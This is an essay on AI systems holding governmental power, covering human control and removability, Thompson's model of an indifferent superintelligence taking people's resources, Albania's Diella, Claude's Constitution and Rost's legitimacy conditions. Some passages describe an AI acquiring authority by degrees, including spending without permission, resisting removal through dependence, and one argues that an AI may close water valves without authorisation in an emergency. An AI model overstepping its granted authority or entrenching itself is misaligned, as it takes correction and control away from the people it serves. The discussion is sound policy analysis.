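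Members can refuse to renew only if the country could manage without the AI. If the health ministry has dismissed everyone who knew how to draw up a budget, voting against the AI would leave nurses unpaid. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. A ministry could likewise leave some hospitals' budgets to human officials every year. With the numbers in the model, the officials would have to handle more than 23 per cent of the decisions to avoid losing their skills. Some of their budgets would be worse than the AI's, and patients would bear some of the harm.

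A government should also test the changeover in advance, as hospitals test their backup generators. For one month a year, a province could draw up its budgets and pay its staff without the AI. Officials might find that only the AI could read the records, or that nobody else had the passwords.

People also have to be able to carry out the changeover against the AI's advice. A well-aligned AI might predict that removing it would cause deaths, and the prediction might be correct. If removing it required its agreement, the country would be in Bosnia's position, where supervision can't end without the approval of the Steering Board that oversees it. Officials would therefore need physical control of the computers, and the courts and police would have to take their orders from people.

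If all this worked, the population would control the AI's power much as the gambler controls her bank's block on payments, and the republican objection would be much weaker. The AI would also have much less authority than the argument for a better ruler was meant to justify, because people could dismiss it even for bad reasons.

This control would be hard to preserve. After thirty years, companies would have adapted to the AI, laws would have been changed to fit it, and few officials would remember working without it. Some of its decisions would also be difficult to reverse. A new government could replace the AI's budget within a year, but it could not easily move a town back into a valley that the AI had flooded for a reservoir.

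### Leaving for a rival ruler

People who cannot remove an AI may still have some protection if they can leave it. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models how a superintelligence would treat people if it gave no weight to their welfare. In the paper's example, the superintelligence wants to make paperclips and people own the zinc it needs. It is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas, and people can move some of their production there.

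In each period the AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or skim, which means taking only part. Buying is always the worst choice for the AI, since it can take zinc without paying. Say it gains *S* from stealing, *T* from skimming, and *s* in each period after people have fled. Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T* and *T* larger than *s*, and that after one theft people flee for good. The AI's patience is a number *δ* between 0 and 1, the value it puts on a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. It does at least as well by skimming if

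*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose stealing yields 10, skimming yields 6, and each period after a flight yields 2. Compared with skimming, stealing brings in 4 more now and 4 less in every later period. The AI will skim rather than steal if *δ*, the value it places on the next period's gains relative to today's, is at least 0.5.

Thompson then removes the rivals, so that people have nowhere else to go. A patient AI still takes only part of the zinc, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. It may even commit to a fixed tax schedule to encourage them. In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, and people protect themselves by producing just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it cares little about the future.

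All of this depends on the AI wanting something that people produce. Thompson argues that it might leave routine work to people even if it could do the work better, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. But if it could build cheap machines for that work, threatening to leave would give people no leverage, because the AI wouldn't need what they produce. Thompson also accepts that rival AIs might collude.

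A benevolent AI could learn from people leaving, even though it would not need the threat of lost zinc to treat them well. If a tenth of a province moved to a neighbouring one under a different AI, the AI they left would have evidence that something was wrong, because moving house is hard enough that people seldom do it on a whim. Being able to leave easily would also make people less dependent on any one ruler's goodwill. It would not give them self-government, since they could only choose between rulers and would have no part in making either one's laws.

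Leaving is also easiest for the young and the skilled. Geidt writes in EUalive that young Bosnians go to Vienna or Munich instead of building careers at home. When judges and accountants leave, it is harder for those who remain to show that they can govern themselves, so the freedom to leave can prolong the administration.

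## AI systems in government and the limits that could be set on them

Nobody yet has an AI ruler to leave, but many governments already use AI in their decisions. How much power this gives the AI is a matter of degree. Suppose Petra claims a disability benefit. An AI could have any of four degrees of power over her:

1. Advising: the AI recommends refusing her claim, and an official decides.
2. Deciding under human review: the AI refuses the claim, but an official or a court can overturn the refusal.
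3. Deciding finally in a narrow field: nobody can overturn the refusal, but the AI decides nothing except disability claims.
4. Ruling broadly: the AI decides claims, writes the rules on who qualifies and sets the taxes that pay for it all.

Most AI in government only advises. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites a 2025 OECD review of AI in public purchasing, in which 54 per cent of the systems helped officials plan before a tender and 31 per cent helped with the tender itself. In October 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced 83 AI assistants for his party's members of parliament (McCarthy Tétrault, *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, 2025).

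Advice can still strongly influence decisions. Some American judges have used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this as long as judges received warnings about the program's limits (Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). COMPAS's maker kept the formula secret, and later research found the program no more accurate than untrained volunteers.

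Deciding under human review is less common. In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. A clinician must confirm any refusal. According to Brojka, public bodies in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe have used AI to filter claims for social aid, and have withdrawn systems that turned out to discriminate. But correction can come late. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud before the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

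No government has let an AI rule broadly, and none is known to have made an AI's decisions final even in a narrow field. But officials who are required to review an AI's decisions may not have time to examine them. An official who has to check 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania looks like an exception, because its cabinet includes an AI. On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional costume, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with the job of overseeing public procurement (EUISS, 2025). Procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, has been a frequent source of corruption in Albania. Fortune (2025) reported that 82 of parliament's 140 members voted to approve the cabinet's programme, while the opposition boycotted the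 vote.

Diella's legal powers are much smaller than the title of minister suggests. Kayser-Bril writes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albania's constitution does not allow for an AI minister, because a minister must be a person who answers to citizens.

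In October 2026 a majority of the Constitutional Court rejected a request by thirty-nine opposition members of parliament to annul parts of two presidential decrees. In the text of the decision, given in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court states that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The judges held that the decrees affected only Rama and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law.

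The court published its full reasons in November, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). It described Diella as a program for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity, and concluded that the rules on who may serve as a minister did not apply. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

The ruling keeps a machine from acquiring a minister's powers, but Diella would still have a minister's influence if officials came to follow its advice almost automatically. Countries have rules about ministers' other jobs and interests because ministers influence decisions, and Diella would not be subject to those rules.

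So far there is little advice from Diella to follow. Fourteen months after Diella's appointment, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would collect a company's records from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications, the setting of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions. Six days earlier, Rama had said he was aiming for a process run entirely through AI (24 ore's *Rama*). The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

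If people keep making the decisions, Diella will only advise. Albanian law already permits somewhat more. Brojka explains that, since a 2024 amendment, an AI may automatically freeze a tender after a complaint and unfreeze it. That would be a decision under human review if officials could reverse it. The amendment does not settle which institution is liable if the AI makes a mistake. Brojka regards Rama's announcements about Diella as close to public relations.

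### Who rules when an AI decides

If the new system one day chooses a company to build a road, it will have no relatives among the bidders, but somebody selected its training data, wrote its instructions and can change both. Kayser-Bril warns that a government could use this access to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. The system could also favour bidders without any tampering, because an AI trained on past tenders would tend to favour the companies that had won them corruptly. The state agency that built Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to the journalists' network OCCRP (24 ore's *OCCRP*).

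Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, distinguish governance by AI from governance of AI. An AI that chooses the road builder is governance by AI, while a law that limits which contracts it may award is governance of AI. They conclude that much of today's global governance of AI lacks properties that legitimacy requires, and that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would also damage legitimacy.

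Their argument assumes that legitimacy needs at least a democratic minimum, which a defender of AI rule would deny. But the distinction matters to that defender too, because if three executives can change an AI's goals, they have power over any country it governs, even if it governs well.

Companies also build values into their AI systems that no legislature has chosen. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports a test of four leading language models on moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. All four models were more willing than human participants to divert it. Two other dilemmas involved pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and letting one patient die to save five. In both, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three usually did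 so.

A health ministry might have an AI draft its rules for overcrowded emergency wards, then change supplier to save money. The new AI might draft rules that sacrifice patients whom the old one would have protected. Answers to trolley problems may not predict how a model drafts rules, though, and officials could notice the change. If they didn't, the purchasing department would have decided which patients to protect, a moral question that belonged to parliament.

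### A constitution written by a company

One remedy is for companies to publish the values they train into their models. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training and calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The document says Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this passage and calls the document the most sophisticated of its kind.

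The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives three tests of whether power is legitimate: whether people gained it through a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can check it, and whether they use it openly. An AI ruler that nobody could remove would do badly on these tests, so Claude should presumably refuse to help install one, even if the ruler were Claude.

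The constitution also gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to retrain Claude or shut it down. Claude may decline to take part in a power grab, but it is not supposed to resist retraining. If Anthropic came under worse management, the new managers could rewrite the constitution and train a model that would cooperate in a power grab.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi accepts that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft, but criticises Anthropic for not addressing who is in charge of it. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, thinks the document is good enough to make people complacent about who should be writing such rules.

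Anthropic could reply that somebody has to choose a model's values before releasing it, and that outsiders can at least criticise a published choice. This defence is reasonable for a chatbot, whose users can switch to another, but much weaker for an AI that decides benefit claims, because claimants cannot switch. A company's expertise does not settle who should choose the values either. Rost cites research in which rules that members of the public had deliberated on guided an AI's behaviour as effectively as rules written by experts.

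Anthropic wrote the document for its mainline, general-access models. It also has some specialised models that do not fully fit the document, and an AI built for a ministry might be one of them.

### Judges, central bankers and regulators

Democracies already give a great deal of power to people whom nobody elected. Judges send people to prison, central bankers raise the cost of mortgages, and regulators take medicines off the market. Four features make this tolerable to most people:

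- A narrow task. A central bank sets interest rates but cannot decide how many teachers to hire.
- A legal basis. Parliament passes a law that creates the body and defines its powers.
- Review. Judges give reasons and higher courts can overrule them, while central bankers have to publish minutes and testify to parliament.
- Removability. Governments can replace a central bank's governor at the end of a term, and parliament can change the bank's mandate.

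Power can be revocable even when the person who holds it is hard to remove. Most countries, for example, deliberately make judges hard to dismiss so that they can rule against the government, but parliament can usually change the law that the judges apply.

Voters also accept central banks because they can see the results. If the bank's target is 2 per cent inflation and prices rise by 9 per cent, voters can tell that something has gone wrong without any training in economics.

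People may want a say mainly because it helps them get good results. In an experiment Engel describes, participants earned money through a tedious task and had to pay 30 per cent of it as a tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay extra to influence the choice of organisation instead of leaving it to chance. The more influence they could buy, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most participants also correctly expected others to pick organisations that they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted a say so that the money would go where they wanted. If that is true of politics, many people might accept an AI that reliably did what they wanted. But voters often disagree about which causes are acceptable, while these participants mostly agreed.

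A legislature could give an AI a narrow task and a legal basis by passing a law, but German constitutional law requires more. Engel explains that a statute must authorise any interference with freedom or property, and the official who interferes must also hold office through a chain of appointments going back to parliament. An AI holds no office, so an official would have to adopt its decisions and answer for them, as Rama is supposed to do for Diella.

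Review can also limit an AI system that governs, but only to the extent that the reviewers can tell a good decision from a bad one. People can remove the system only if they have kept the skills and the physical control to manage without it.

Like Marta on her island, a central banker also depends on her staff and her neighbours' good opinion, but a law cannot make an AI depend on either.

### Rost's six conditions

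Rost turns concerns like these into a test with six conditions, which he applies to existing institutions and then to an imagined superintelligent authority. He assumes in the authority's favour that its field is limited, that people can legally override it and must reauthorise it at intervals, and that it at least tries to do its job, so its failures are not simply the result of bad motives.

| Condition | What it requires | An existing institution | A superintelligent authority |
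|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A justification for ruling, beyond being good at it | COMPAS in sentencing: partly fails | Fails; a solution needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to questions, and sanctions | Central banks: largely pass | Fails for now; better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Emergency powers: work, but tend to expand | Unsolved; better technology might help |
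| Non-domination | The governed can contest and constrain it | European Commission: some domination remains | Fails; a solution needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | EU check on new laws: weak | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation since 2008: improved, still fragile | Fails; better design might help |

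The EU's yellow card procedure lets national parliaments make the European Commission reconsider a proposed law. Twelve parliaments used it in 2012 against a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because national governments did not support it.

Rost mainly argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. With human institutions, one safeguard can make up for another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and decline to reappoint her. But all these safeguards depend on overseers who can judge how well the ruler is doing. Openness, questioning and sanctions all fail together if an AI is so far beyond its overseers that they cannot judge its performance.

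Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. An AI's reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to read it, and engineers may eventually build those tools. It is incomprehensible if people could read every step and still not understand it. COMPAS was opaque because its maker kept the formula secret, but it was not incomprehensible.

Rost raises the objection that his test is circular. He took the conditions from democratic and republican theory, so an AI that nobody can understand was bound to fail. He replies that the test gives varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass it. The negative verdict on legitimacy follows almost directly from the definition.

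The framework has other weaknesses. Rost rules out any proposal that fails one of the six conditions, yet he grants that no existing institution meets all six perfectly. Applied strictly, the test would rule out central banks too. He also tests each condition on a different institution. He doesn't assess the European Commission on resilience or a central bank on domination, so he gives little support for the claim that the six work as independent checks.

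People can also judge some results without following the reasoning behind them, as Ana can with the building code. Rost suggests limiting an AI to fields where people can judge outcomes this way, and adds that several AIs checking one another might do better than the single one he considers.

### Ninety days of water, then the whole budget

A worked example shows how much depends on the terms of an AI's power. A drought has left a city of 400,000 people with 5.4 billion litres of water and no rain expected for 90 days. At the usual rate of 100 million litres a day, the water will last 54 days. To make it last 90, the city has to cut daily use to 60 million litres, or from 250 litres per person to 150.

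The city's districts cannot agree on who should give up what. The elected council passes a law that lets an AI set the ration for every district and large business each morning for 90 days. Nobody can overturn a ration, but the council can repeal the law, and engineers can work the valves by hand.

The AI does the job well. The council then gives it control of the whole city budget, with no end date.

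| Condition | Water for 90 days | The whole budget, with no end date |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | An elected council set the task, and anyone can read the reservoir gauge | No gauge shows whether schools matter more than parks |
| Accountability | Meters show who got what, but there is no appeal | Results take years, and the AI sets its auditors' funding |
| Corrigibility | The law lapses, and engineers can take over | The council must vote to end it, and the old budget staff have left |
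| Non-domination | Water users depend on the AI, but only briefly | Everyone who needs city money depends on it, including the council |
| Subsidiarity | The districts tried to agree and failed | Neighbourhoods could run their own parks and libraries |
| Resilience | Each district can fall back on fixed hours of supply | One error can reach every service at once |

The AI is equally kind and competent in both cases. It does reasonably well on the water and badly on the budget because the cases differ in what the AI does, how long it rules and what means people have of stopping it.

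Even the water law has a fault. If the AI mistakes a hospital laundry for a car wash and cuts off its supply, the owner can only ask the AI to look again. The council could let a duty judge correct a ration within a day, so that the AI's decision would be subject to human review instead of final. The risk to the reserve would be small, since a business wrongly given 50,000 litres a day for the whole 90 days would use less than 0.1 per cent of it.

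The council should also decide whether hospitals come before factories, since that is a question about what matters most. The AI can then plan how to carry out the decision.

Rost describes three ways in which limited authority grows, and each could extend the AI's authority from the water to the budget. The council might like the rationing so much that it adds street cleaning, then parks. A pump might fail in a heatwave and the AI might spend money on repairs without permission, which the council would gratefully approve afterwards. And since pumps need electricity, which costs money, the AI could truthfully tell the council that it cannot manage water without a say in spending. The council would have agreed to each step, possibly without ever voting on whether the AI should run the city.

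### When there is no time to ask

The council had time to debate the drought. Suppose instead that at three in the morning the waterworks' AI detects a poisonous chemical in the main supply. The chemical will reach 40,000 homes in fifteen minutes. The AI can close the valves, but nobody has authorised it to cut off anyone's water, and neither the duty engineer nor the mayor answers the phone.

The case for closing the valves has four parts:

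1. Waiting will cause terrible harm that nobody can undo.
2. Nobody with the authority to decide can do so in time.
3. No milder step would prevent the harm, and engineers can reopen the valves in the morning.
4. Almost everyone affected would want it done, whatever their politics.

If all four are true, the AI should close the valves. The residents consented neither to losing their water nor to drinking poison, so leaving the valves open does not respect their wishes any better. Consent matters largely because it gives people control over their own lives, which they would lose if the water killed them.

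This is a strong argument for a single act, but it doesn't give the AI authority to decide at noon who should get bottled water, because the council can meet by then. Many foreign administrations also began in real emergencies, but they kept their powers long after they could have asked people for their consent.

Under the Roman rules that Rost describes, a dictator could hold office for at most six months and had to preserve the constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Nearly four centuries later Sulla became dictator with no time limit and rewrote the constitution, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whom Rost cites, argues that emergency rule increasingly became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century.

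If an AI with great foresight notices dangers earlier, it has more time to ask before it acts. For example, an AI that expects a dam to fail in three weeks can use that time to show the council its evidence. Noticing dangers that people missed therefore doesn't necessarily give the AI more emergencies to deal with.

The case is hard when a council looks at the evidence and wrongly decides to do nothing. People may die, including some who would have listened to the AI. But the council has the authority to make that decision, and the AI only disagrees with it. If an AI may overrule the council whenever it is sure enough of a disaster, it has the final say on every subject where it can foresee one.
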